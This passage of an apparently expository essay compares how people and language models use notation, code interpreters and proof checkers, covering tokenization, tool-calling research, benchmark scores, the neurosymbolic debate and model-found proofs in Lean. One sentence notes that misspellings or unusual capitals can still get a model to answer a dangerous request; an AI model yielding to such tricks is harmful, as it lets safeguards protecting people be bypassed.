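The comparison between people and models depends a good deal on this dispute. If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, a language model that writes out its steps may reach the same answers as a person with paper, but through a quite different process. If the connectionists are right, both are networks that learned to use external symbols. The spacing experiments favour the connectionists a little, because they show that people use perception where a classical theory would expect them to use rules. The failures of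 Lake and Baroni's network are only weak evidence for the classical side, because the network was small and trained on a single type of task.

### Notation and the brain's language areas

People sometimes say that mathematicians think in notation the way others think in English, and brain imaging offers some evidence on how far the comparison holds. Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the Brain Networks for Advanced Mathematics in Expert Mathematicians*, scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 other academics while they judged spoken statements. When the mathematicians thought about advanced mathematics, they used areas at the sides and front of the brain that also respond to numbers and simple arithmetic, and that hardly overlap with the areas that handle ordinary sentences.

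Results for code are similar. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of Computer Code Relies Primarily on Domain-General Executive Brain Regions*, had programmers read short programs in Python, and ran a second experiment with ScratchJr, a picture-based language. In both experiments, the strongest response came from a network of brain areas that people use for many kinds of demanding problems. The language areas responded strongly to the same problems written as English sentences, but weakly or not at all to code.

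So thinking with notation is apparently not silent English. This doesn't count against the language of thought hypothesis, because Fodor's inner language was never supposed to be English and could be anywhere in the brain. The imaging doesn't show that people think in written symbols either. The mathematicians in Amalric and Dehaene's study were listening, with no formulas to look at, and still used the areas for number. Years of using notation may have trained those areas, but a scan of adults can't separate the effects of training from earlier abilities.

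### Layout and content in language models

The way a language model's software divides text can have an effect comparable to that of spacing on a human reader, although the model doesn't see spaces as a person does. For example, GPT-5 has trouble with certain lengths of number, which Bie and colleagues traced to the grouping of digits. In *Tokenization Counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) found a simple remedy for older OpenAI models, which received 1234567 as 123, 456 and 7. They wrote the number as 1,234,567, which left the sum unchanged, as spacing did with Landy and Goldstone's equations. The commas made the groups line up from the right, as in column addition, and the models added more accurately.

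Layout also matters outside arithmetic. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that changing details such as spacing and punctuation in prompts could change LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Griffiths and colleagues think newer models are no longer extremely sensitive to wording or formatting, but note that misspellings or unusual capitals can still lead a model to answer a dangerous request. The order of examples can matter too. When Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the examples Lake and Baroni's network had to learn from, its accuracy on one type of phrase rose from 46% to 64%.

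People and language models also share a weakness unrelated to layout. Griffiths and colleagues report that both let their knowledge of the world interfere with judging whether a conclusion follows. For example, in the argument "all birds have lungs, and all sparrows have lungs, so all sparrows are birds", the conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. Changing "sparrows" to "cats" makes the mistake obvious. Lampinen sees this interference as evidence that neither people nor models are by nature systematic symbol processors.

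Notation partly remedies this by removing the content that misleads people. An argument about sparrows, for example, becomes "all A are C, all B are C, so all B are A". In *Schemata and Sequential Thought*, Rumelhart and colleagues suggest drawing circles for such problems. A person can draw A and B inside C without making them touch, and see at once that the conclusion may be false.

These parallels are good evidence that both people and models are affected by features that a formal system would ignore, but weaker evidence that they share a mechanism. Close spacing affects people through visual grouping, whereas commas affect a model by changing how separate software splits the number before the network receives it. A person can also notice that the spacing is odd and rewrite the equation. A model can rewrite its input too, but it often has no direct information about how the software split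 it.

### Who invents notations

So far, people and models have mostly used notations that someone else invented. Rumelhart and colleagues thought that inventing new ones might be "the highest human intellectual ability", partly because people find it so hard. They observed that people usually create a new notation by altering an old one, and that later users learn the inventors' insights along with the notation.

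According to *Language as an intellectual tool* (1991), an essay on notation from hieroglyphics to APL, mathematicians once called negative numbers absurd. Fibonacci showed in 1202 that a debt could count as a negative asset, but nobody represented the number scale geometrically for another 400 years, although many very able people worked with numbers during that time.

Zero is a good test for models because Arabic numerals depend on it. *Nothing from Something* (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on arithmetic without zero, then gave them problems that required it. This simple extension was difficult for the models, though earlier training on ordinary language helped. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) describes a GPT-2 model that could not come up with zero by itself but learned it quickly from a few examples. Similarly, most schoolchildren learn about zero from a teacher.

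GPT-2 is a very old model, so its failures are weak evidence about current models, which have found mathematics that people had missed. Lampinen discusses a counterexample that a language model found in 2026 to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for almost 90 years. The model expressed this discovery in algebra that mathematicians already used, so it isn't evidence that models can devise new notation. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* still treats as an open question whether language models can form abstractions that go beyond new combinations of old ones.

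The same paper offers a reason why they might not. People have small memories, and a good abstraction lets them express a long idea with a short symbol. A language model can use far more computation on a problem, so it has less need to abbreviate. For instance, programs written by models often repeat the same code where a tidy programmer would name it once and reuse it. The paper speculates that finding new abstractions may take changes in the design of models as well as greater size. Developers could also create the need artificially by rewarding a model for shorter solutions.

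Very few people have invented a notation that others adopted, and those who did built on centuries of earlier notation. Comparing a single model with the whole history of mathematics would be as unfair as comparing it with a person who has real disks. *Math Takes Two* (2026) proposes a fairer test, in which artificial agents with no training in human language or mathematics have to develop symbols for what they see by communicating with each other. Success would show that networks can invent a notation without borrowing one, but not whether a language model can, because a language model has already read about numbers in thousands of books.

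## Code interpreters and who gets the credit

Iverson wanted a notation that people could think in and a computer could run. Language models now use programming languages similarly, writing a program and leaving the calculation to an interpreter. Researchers disagree about whether to credit the result to the network, the symbol system it calls, or the people who built both.

### One tool call from start to finish

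Take the question of how many prime numbers there are below 10,000. Some mathematicians know the answer, but nobody works it out in their head. A model with a Python interpreter might write this program, with markers before and after it that the harness can detect:

```
n = 10000
prime = [True] * n
prime[0] = prime[1] = False
for i in range(2, n):
    if prime[i]:
        for j in range(i * i, n, i):
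            prime[j] = False
print(sum(prime))
```

The program lists the numbers from 0 to 9,999 and marks them all as prime, then unmarks 0 and 1. Working up from 2, it unmarks the multiples of each number still marked. It can start from the number's square, because any smaller multiple has a smaller factor and is already unmarked. The last line counts the remaining marks. This is the sieve of Eratosthenes, an ancient Greek method that works just as well on paper.

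When the harness detects the closing marker, it stops running the network and passes the program to Python. The interpreter carries out the unmarking step 16,979 times, often more than once for the same number, and prints `1229`. The harness then adds those four digits to the text and runs the network again. The network only has to write a sentence saying that there are 1,229 primes below 10,000.

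A programmer would type a similar program, run it, read the number off the screen and perhaps paste it into an email. Crossing the numbers out by hand, at one a second, would take nearly five hours.

Python will run a program even if its logic is wrong. Without the third line, the prime-counting program prints 1,231 because it counts 0 and 1 as primes. A programmer could catch this by changing the limit to 10. The program would then print 6, but there are only four primes below 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). A model can run the same check with a second tool call, but someone has to think of checking.

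A model may answer this question from memory, because 1,229 appears in many tables. The number of primes below 9,900, which is 1,220, would be a better test of tool use.

### How models learned to call tools

At first, people used examples in the prompt to show models what to do. In *PAL* (2022), Gao, Madaan and colleagues gave Codex, an OpenAI model, word problems solved with short Python programs, followed by a new problem. If a baker has 23 rolls and sells five bags of three, the model might write `left = 23 - 5 * 3`, and Python would do the arithmetic. Codex solved 72% of a set of primary school problems with this method, known as program-aided prompting, compared with about 66% using a chain of thought in English.

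The gap grew when Gao and colleagues put numbers of up to seven digits into the problems. Accuracy fell below 25% with English steps, but only to about 61% with programs. In many of the failures they checked, the English steps were almost the same as before, so the model still had the right method but got the arithmetic wrong.

In another test, Codex wrote the program and then predicted its output without running it. It solved about 23% of the original problems this way, barely more than the 20% it solved with no working. Nearly all the benefit therefore depended on running the program.

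Program-aided prompting calls for a program every time, so the model doesn't have to decide whether to use one. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues at Meta wanted a model that could identify when a tool would help. In *Toolformer* (2023), they had the model GPT-J insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept only those that made the following words easier to predict.

Suppose a text reports that 400 of 1,400 people passed a test, or 29%. A calculator call for 400 ÷ 1,400, placed just before the percentage, returns 0.29 and makes "29" much easier to predict. Schick and colleagues measured this with the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the words that actually follow, with the nearest words counting most. They kept a call if

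*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ τ

where *L*⁺ is the loss when the model can read the call and its result, and τ is a threshold. *L*⁻ is the loss with no call or with the call but no result, whichever is lower. To take some invented numbers, say the model gives "29" a probability of 5% with no call, 6% with the call alone and 80% with the result. Counting only that word, *L*⁻ is 2.81 and *L*⁺ is 0.22, so the result reduces the loss by 2.59.

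After training on text that contained the surviving calls, the model solved 40.4% of one set of arithmetic word problems. The original GPT-J solved 7.5%, and GPT-3, a model about 26 times larger, solved 14.0%. When Schick and colleagues blocked the tool calls, the trained model still solved 14.8%. They suggest that training on many calculations and their results had improved the model's own arithmetic. A network can therefore gain some skill by training on a tool's output.

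Toolformer's filter selects calls that help predict existing text, which isn't quite the same as solving a problem. Developers have since turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. In *ReTool* (2025), Feng and colleagues let a model with 32 billion parameters pause its reasoning to run code, and rewarded it only for the final answer. The model reached 67% on problems from an American high school contest after 400 training steps, while a version trained without code reached 40% after 1,080. It also learned to correct its code after an error message. OpenAI described a similar approach when it released o3 in 2025, and said that training had taught the model when to use tools as well as how.

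Programmers also learn from experience which problems are worth writing a program for. But a model learns this before anyone uses it, and the people who run it still choose its tools.

### Scores with and without tools

Some tests publish two scores for the same model. The benchmark *Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 questions at the edge of human knowledge. The scores below, which include figures collected by CodingFleet and LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, are for leading models from 2026:

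| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (August version) | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |

Tools helped every model, but a better network could help just as much. Claude Mythos Preview did better without tools than GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did with them. Tools also changed the ranking, moving DeepSeek's model from behind Claude Opus 4.8 to ahead of it.

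These gains do not measure what a code interpreter contributes. For Claude Mythos Preview, "with tools" meant web search and page fetching as well as code execution, and the harness also condensed the context every 50,000 tokens so that the model could work for longer. Many of the questions depend on specialist facts, which a model can look up. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the test, had another model review the transcripts, and counted answers found on such sites as wrong. DeepSeek did not specify its tools, so its larger gain might come from different ones. The experiment with Codex is much older, but it isolates the interpreter far better because the only change was whether Python ran the program.

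### Why an interpreter is unlike paper

Someone who works out 343 × 822 correctly on paper has shown that they can multiply digits, carry and add, but someone who gets 1,229 from Python has shown only that they can find a working program, which they may have copied from a website.

The 1986 argument about written multiplication worked because the person did all the steps and the paper only kept the results. It does not carry over to Python, which is itself a classical symbol system. We can explain why Python counts correctly without a theory of pattern recognition. A correct chain of thought, unlike a correct tool call, is therefore some evidence that a network can carry out an exact method with the help of written marks.

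In principle, this weakens the parallel with pen and paper equally for people and for models. Neither the programmer nor the model performed the 16,979 unmarking steps, so if the model gets no credit for them, the programmer doesn't either.

In practice, the loss has often been greater for models. A programmer who can write the sieve can nearly always work through it on paper for the primes below 100, so the program is good evidence that they can also do the calculation by hand. That inference was unreliable for the models of 2025, which could write a program for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi but made mistakes listing the moves for eight or nine disks. It is more reliable for newer models, which make far fewer mistakes in long calculations.

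People also interpret tool-assisted results differently for programmers and for models. Nobody thinks that a programmer who used a script counted 1,229 primes in their head, but a company may publish a single score for "the model" that includes work done by Python and a search engine.

### Marcus and the claim of vindication

Marcus has argued for about thirty years that AI needs both networks and symbol systems, because networks learn well but generalise badly, while symbol systems do the reverse. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) says that a model that calls Python combines the two. In one of his examples, ChatGPT drew a small crossword without running code and listed REACT as one of the down answers, but the letters in the grid spelled RCRCT. When o3 used code, it built proper grids quickly.

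In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus extends the argument to the harness. Marcus points to a part at the centre of Claude Code's leaked source code that has 3,167 lines, 486 branch points and 12 levels of nested conditions. Marcus writes that early AI researchers such as John McCarthy would have recognised it, and that it shows Anthropic did not trust a network alone to get patterns right. Marcus (May 2026) called the laboratories' use of harnesses and symbolic tools "absolute vindication".

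Some of this quarrel is about what "neurosymbolic" means. The 2025 essay quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who considers it obvious that a language model with a code interpreter is neurosymbolic. In a footnote, Belle and Marcus leave open whether adding a Python interpreter counts in the same way as adding a satisfiability solver. There is good reason for caution, because in Kautz's puzzle about the three houses, GPT-4 only described the problem and the solver searched for the answer, whereas in the prime-counting example, the model supplies the method and Python follows it line by line.

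Counting the harness, the software that runs the model, makes "neurosymbolic" an even broader term, because almost all software contains conditions and loops. Marcus calls GPT-2 a pure language model, but GPT-2 also needed an ordinary program to split up its input, pick each token and run the network again. If a deterministic loop around a network makes a system neurosymbolic, then every chatbot built on a language model has always been neurosymbolic. A narrower definition would have to specify how much the ordinary software must do before it counts.

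The opponents may also have been objecting to something other than code interpreters. Marcus quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying in 2018 that recent progress had not come from "people putting programs inside", and replies that a code interpreter is exactly that. But the interpreter is inside the product and outside the network. In Scientific American, Richard Sutton, another leading AI researcher, says that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element" is probably a mistake. Python is symbolic, but nobody wrote knowledge about the exam questions into it. According to the same article, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considers neurosymbolic approaches incompatible with the way networks learn. Tool calls mostly avoid that problem, because training can adjust only the network and treat Python's output as text for it to read.

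Two people could agree about everything that happens in the prime-counting example and still disagree about whether to call the system neurosymbolic. Marcus's predictions are more informative than that label.

Symbolic tools do raise accuracy. This can't settle the dispute between Marcus and the connectionists, because Rumelhart and colleagues also expected a pattern recogniser to do better with external symbols.

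Another question is what networks can achieve without such tools. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, Marcus took its results on *Humanity's Last Exam* as a sign that adding computing power alone was bringing diminishing returns, even though scores were still far from the maximum, while tools helped dramatically. Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools, and Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model at once, scored 44.4% with them. Claude Mythos Preview has since scored 56.8% without tools. Networks therefore had much more room to improve than the Grok 4 results suggested, although better training methods may have contributed as much to the improvement as scale did.

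Marcus has a partial defence. Models tested "without tools" can still use a long chain of thought, and the 2025 essay argues that reasoning models borrow from classical AI the idea of searching through several solutions. Developers may also have used symbolic programs to generate training data. The newer scores therefore show that a network can do well without an interpreter while answering, but they don't show that it could have learned to do so without one.

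Belle and Marcus make the stronger claim that a solver separate from the language model is "unavoidable" for logical reasoning. If they mean that accuracy requires one, two results count against the claim. GPT-6.1 Sol does near-perfect arithmetic without code, and models have won olympiad medals without symbolic tools. The claim is still reasonable if they mean that a solver is needed to guarantee correct answers, since test scores can't provide that guarantee.

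The 2025 essay also predicted that coding agents would break down on complex tasks that require reasoning, because a network that relies on similar examples still writes the code. The prediction is useful because it applies even to systems that Marcus calls neurosymbolic, but it has held up poorly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes software migrations that its engineers could not feasibly have done otherwise. Marcus could credit the improved harness, but the same harness would not complete such migrations with GPT-2 as its model.

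### Tools and their user

In *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, Lampinen accepts that symbol systems are useful but denies that this vindicates a symbolic theory of the mind. A model may write equations, run programs or check a result with a solver, but Lampinen considers these tools as irrelevant to how its intelligence works as they are to how a mathematician's does. Lampinen contrasts this view with the hypothesis of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, that symbol manipulation is necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. In a 2025 essay, Marcus agrees only in part, calling the neurosymbolic approach probably necessary but not sufficient.

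People also disagree about whether the network or the symbolic solver should be in charge. According to The Decoder, Lampinen says the idea that a network should merely assist an exact symbolic solver gets real intelligence "precisely backwards". The prime-counting example doesn't fit either view perfectly, because the network's output specifies when to use Python and what Python should do, but the harness runs the network and could refuse the call.

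If the network supplies the intelligence, changing the network should greatly affect performance even when the tools stay much the same. The evidence mostly supports this. Every developer has the same access to Python, yet models with tools still differ widely in their scores on *Humanity's Last Exam*. Song and colleagues also found that reasoning models benefited more from an interpreter than their non-reasoning counterparts did.

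That evidence explains why some systems do better than others, but not how much any one system's performance depends on its tools. If everyone in a race rides the same bicycle, the differences in their times come from the riders, but all of them would be slower on foot. Codex solved about 20% of the problems by answering directly and 72% by writing programs that Python ran, while Python alone would have solved none. The extra 52 points required both Codex and Python, so the credit for them is hard to divide.

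Lampinen has good reason to say that a tool's success reveals little about how its user works internally. If calling a solver does not show that a network reasons with symbols, then using algebra software does not show that a mathematician's brain does. But the point also limits what connectionists can claim. Python's correct answers are not evidence that the network could have reasoned exactly without it, or that human thought resembles a network. Griffiths and colleagues have to support their case with what networks do without tools, such as combining ideas and learning quickly.

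### Guest and the people behind the machine

Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, gives the credit to people. Guest (2026), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, defines AI as a relationship between people and technology in which artefacts appear to perform some human cognitive labour. On this definition, even an abacus or an alarm clock can count as AI. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Guest compares three aids to calculation:

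| Artefact | Compared with | What the user supplies | Effect on skill | Guest's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus | Mental arithmetic | All the thinking | Adds a new skill | Enhancement |
| Calculator | An adult who already knows arithmetic | Numbers and an operation | None | Replacement |
| Digital computer | A human computer | Code and its input | Loss of skill | Displacement |

The labels describe a relationship, so the same device can have different labels. A calculator is displacement for a child who has not yet learned to add, because the child can use it to avoid learning. Guest illustrates the third row with the women who calculated for NASA before electronic computers took over the work. One of them, Katherine Johnson, recalled that her colleagues later asked her to check a trajectory a computer had produced. She could check it because she knew how to do the calculation herself.

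The defensible version of Guest's argument concerns where a machine's ability came from and whose work people overlook. Guest writes that a calculator "really does take over arithmetic", and the prime-counting example also makes it hard to defend the claim that machines never do cognitive work. People invented the sieve, built Python and wrote the code that the model learned from, but nobody crossed out the numbers while the program ran. Guest mentions the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine in which a hidden person controlled the moves, but there is no such person inside Python.

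Marcus and Lampinen largely ignore how this version affects the person who asked. A programmer who writes the sieve leaves the steps to the computer but still supplies the method. Someone who asks a chatbot supplies neither, and may never see the code. They then can't tell that the program has counted 0 and 1 as primes.

Under Guest's scheme, displacement should leave people less skilled, which can be tested. Guest cites the Turkish experiment, in which the plain chatbot left students weaker in the exam but the tutoring version, built on the same model, did not. This result fits the idea that the label depends on the relationship, but it fits less well with Guest's general claim that chatbots harm the chance to learn anything substantial, since a few instructions and some teacher-written hints removed the measured harm.

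Guest also objects to testing models with the methods of psychology, arguing that this assumes from the start that models are comparable to living things. The objection is strong against inferring from a test score that a model understands, but much weaker against comparing performance. An engineer could time Katherine Johnson and an electronic computer on the same trajectory calculation and count their errors without assuming that the computer had a mind.

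## Finding and checking mathematical proofs

A proof checker only tests an argument that somebody has already written, whereas a Python interpreter computes an answer. Mathematicians write most of their proofs in ordinary language mixed with symbols, and leave out steps that a trained reader can supply. A formal proof includes every step. Each line is written in an exact language and follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a program can check the whole proof by applying the rules, whatever the subject.

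### A short proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language with a built-in proof checker. This is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b m n : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first three lines state the theorem. If a is twice some whole number m, and b is twice some whole number n, then a + b is twice m + n. The last line is the proof, and `rw` is short for "rewrite". It changes the claim in three steps:

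| Rewrite with | Claim that remains |
|---|---|
| (start) | a + b = 2 × (m + n) |
| `ha`, which says what a is | 2 × m + b = 2 × (m + n) |
| `hb`, which says what b is | 2 × m + 2 × n = 2 × (m + n) |
| `Nat.mul_add`, a library rule for multiplying out brackets | 2 × m + 2 × n = 2 × m + 2 × n |

The two sides are now identical, so Lean accepts the proof. If the author forgets `hb`, the left side still contains b, so Lean reports an error and prints the unproved equation.

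Commands like `rw` build a more detailed proof, which a small program at Lean's core checks against the rules of logic. The check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the commands. Unless the core program has a bug, a wrong guess wastes time but can't get an invalid proof accepted.

Lean cannot check whether the theorem is the one its author had in mind, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 points out in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a theorem about subtraction may mean something its author did not intend. People still have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, although these are usually much shorter than the proof.

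Formal proofs are long because they include steps that people skip. In *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example from a short proof about randomised algorithms. One step requires *n*ᵏ × 2⁻ⁿ to be less than 1, where *n* is the length of the input and *k* is fixed. If *k* is 2, this fails for lengths 2, 3 and 4, so a formal proof has to treat short inputs separately. The formal proof also has to show that a computer can combine some simple operations on bits in a reasonable time. Fortnow had left this out of an earlier account of the proof because it was so obviously true, but it is very complicated to formalise.

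### How mathematicians work

Hardly anyone finds a proof by writing formal steps. Lampinen, in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, quotes the mathematician Paul Cohen, who said that to think productively, people have to forget the formal language and use every intuitive and informal method they have. Another mathematician, Saunders Mac Lane, wrote that strict formalism "can't explain which of many formulas matter". Someone might try small cases, draw a picture, notice a resemblance to an older problem and guess at a statement that would be enough to prove the result. They write the argument out once it looks right, and often find a gap as they do. Cohen and Mac Lane were describing what the work is like for the person doing it, so their remarks don't settle whether the brain has symbols of its own.

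Very few proofs are ever formalized, because until recently this took experts years. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, is 129 pages long. Mathematicians had been working towards a formal version for years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote one in 11 days, largely on its own. The formal proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

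In December 2020 the German mathematician Peter Scholze publicly challenged people who use proof assistants to formalise the proof of a difficult theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had worked out. Much of their later work would depend on the theorem, and he was not completely sure of the argument. A group led by Johan Commelin used the proof assistant Lean to confirm the part that worried him about six months later, and finished the rest in 2022. Scholze said that the exercise had also taught him what made the argument work, because the formalisers kept asking about details.

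### Two years at the olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, school students attempt six problems worth seven points each. They work in two sessions of four and a half hours each, without calculators or the internet (Edwards, 2025, *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*).

*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) describes how two systems performed on that year's problems. People first translated the problems into formal languages. AlphaProof combined a language model with a search method that had earlier mastered chess and Go. The model generated steps, Lean checked them, and the search continued from the steps Lean accepted. AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five students solved. AlphaGeometry 2, which pairs a language model with a symbolic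 program for geometry, solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translation. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging.

A year later, two companies' models read the official problems in English and wrote their proofs in English.

| | Students | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | OpenAI's model, 2025 |
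|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | Gold from 29 in 2024 and from 35 in 2025 | 28 (silver) | 35 (gold) | 35 (gold) |
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | From minutes to three days for a problem | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Outside aids | No calculators or internet | Translations by people, Lean, a geometry program | No tools; general hints and a collection of solutions | No tools or internet |

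In 2024, 58 of the 609 students won gold. In 2025, 26 of the 630 students scored higher than the two models, and five of them had full marks, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*. Both models solved the same five problems and missed the sixth, as Willison (2025) reports in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

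Lampinen argues that the systems improved when developers removed the requirement to reason in strictly checkable steps. The scores are consistent with that but don't prove it, because the two years had different problems and the 2025 models were newer and trained differently. Nobody has published a test of one model on the same problems with and without Lean. The 2025 results do show that a network can reach gold level without using a checker while solving the problems.

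The 2025 contest was also a much fairer comparison between people and models than the Tower of Hanoi dispute. Students had paper, models had written reasoning, and neither had an active tool. But Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, explain that Gemini could explore several solutions at once and combine them, which a student can't do. Its instructions included tips on approaching olympiad problems, and its developers gave it access to a collection of good solutions to other problems. Students also get plenty of tips and worked solutions from their coaches, but they have to rely on memory during the contest. Luong and Lockhart do not say whether Gemini could look at the collection while it worked on the contest problems.

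### The Jacobian counterexample

Olympiad problems have known answers, but mathematicians did not know whether the Jacobian conjecture had a counterexample until a language model found one in July 2026.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. One such map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). It is easy to undo, because y is unchanged and subtracting y² from the first entry recovers x. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. For this map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map will undo the first.

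To disprove it, someone had to find a map with a constant determinant that sends two different points to the same place. Terence Tao sets out the new example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It turns (x, y, z) into three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). A patient reader can check this by hand. For the second point, the last expression is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

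Finding the map was far harder than checking it. The determinant of a map like this could have terms up to degree 18, and Tao counts 1,299 coefficients that must all be zero for the determinant to be constant. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, and the map uses three polynomials. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map.

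Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model, Claude Fable, with work leading to the map. They checked the example with Isabelle, another proof assistant, and Lean versions appeared on the day of the announcement. Lampinen adds that the model was general-purpose.

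The checking is completely public, but much less is known about the search. Tao says only that the search used Fable, and Lampinen guesses that the model wrote equations and perhaps programs along the way. Neither they nor Ramos and colleagues say whether Fable ran algebra software, how many attempts it made, or how far people steered it. Many human discoveries are also checked in public after a mostly private search.

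### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP less than four hours apart. Leslie Valiant had proposed the statement in 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for larger grids also differ only in their plus and minus signs. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) uses the three-by-three grid with the digits 1 to 9 in order, whose determinant is 0 and whose permanent is 450.

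There are shortcuts for finding the determinant of a large grid, because the minus signs let a computer simplify the grid as it goes. Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent if a computer can only add and multiply. Anthropic's proof shows that an *n* × *n* grid needs at least

2^(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3))

operations for large *n*, where *c* is some positive constant, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). This outgrows every polynomial. Any power *n*ᵏ equals 2^(*k* log *n*), and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually overtakes any fixed multiple of log *n*.

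Unlike the Jacobian map, the claimed proof of VP ≠ VNP takes a long argument. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, and that Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. 新智元 reports that OpenAI's Lean version has about 440,000 lines and takes a different route.

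Without a checker, small errors would add up over a text this long, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. Even if only one line in 10,000 were wrong, all 73,000 lines would be right in about one of every 1,500 attempts. A checker lets the model repair each bad line and try again, and readers don't have to trust the model.

Neither Faisal nor Fortnow describes how Claude searched for the proof. It may have tested partial ideas in Lean from the start, or used Lean only after it had a finished argument. The same question is open for OpenAI's proof.

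More is public about OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* reports OpenAI's figures that about 10,000 AI agents worked at once for 88 hours to reach a solution, and that putting it into Lean took another 17 hours. The final formalisation was therefore a separate and much shorter stage, though the agents might also have used proof checkers during the first 88 hours.

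In 2022, Fortnow thought AI was a long way from taking one of his papers, filling in the details and verifying the proof. He writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he failed to imagine models finding the proofs themselves within five years.

### Producing ideas and rejecting errors

A symbol system can help someone find an idea or catch a mistake. Written algebra often helps with both. Rearranging an equation may reveal an unnoticed pattern, or it may lead to 0 = 1, which shows there is a mistake. A proof checker mainly helps catch mistakes. That was Scholze's purpose in having a proof checked, and the better understanding that resulted was a bonus.

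For models, the division of work depends on the system. AlphaGeometry 2's symbolic program checked steps and also worked out what followed from a diagram. To solve the 2024 problem, the system added a new point, which created several pairs of similar triangles that the proof needed. In AlphaProof, the network suggested steps and Lean ruled some of them out. The 2025 models had to both suggest and check steps themselves. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's model answered that it could not solve the sixth problem, which is some evidence that these models could check their own work.

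Even with a perfect checker, finding a proof can require good ideas, because Lean accepts any valid step, including useless ones, and there can be too many sequences of steps to try them all. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, with ten valid choices at each. That makes 10²⁰ sequences, and a computer testing a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years. A program therefore needs a way to pick out promising steps, and in AlphaProof the network largely did this. This supports Lampinen's view that the checker does not drive the proof, at least for problems too large for brute force.

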